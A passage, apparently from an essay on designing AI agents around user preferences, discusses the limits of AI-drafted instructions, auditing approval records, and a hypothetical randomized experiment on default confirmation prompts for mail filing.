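But the draft can be wrong. In the lottery experiment, GPT-5.4's instructions predicted people's choices no better than the instructions people had written themselves. A record of approvals also includes any that the user gave without paying attention, so it should show results as well as clicks. If three clients wrote back to correct a date, the translator should know that before she hands over the other confirmations to the agent.

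### Varying defaults at random

Assigning default settings at random can show how willing people are to switch to the setting they asked for. A developer should try this only with actions that are harmless and easy to undo, such as filing mail in folders, and should tell users about it. Suppose 200 people say at sign-up that they want the agent to ask before it files anything. Half start with prompts on and half with them off. After a month, 90% of the first group and 60% of the second have prompts on.

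The 60% cared enough about what they had said to change the setting. In the first group, 10% turned off the prompts they had requested. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the remaining 30% keep whichever setting they start with. The experiment adds to the earlier calculation about defaults because everyone in it had stated the same preference, and it separates those who act on that preference from those who don't.

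It doesn't show what the 30% want. They may never have noticed the setting. *Nudging to donate organs* also discusses the possibility that people take a default as a recommendation from experts. Such users may have no settled preference, or they may sincerely want whatever the experts advise. The developer could tell a random half of users that it chose their starting setting at random. If fewer users in that half keep the setting, some in the other half were probably following what they took to be advice.
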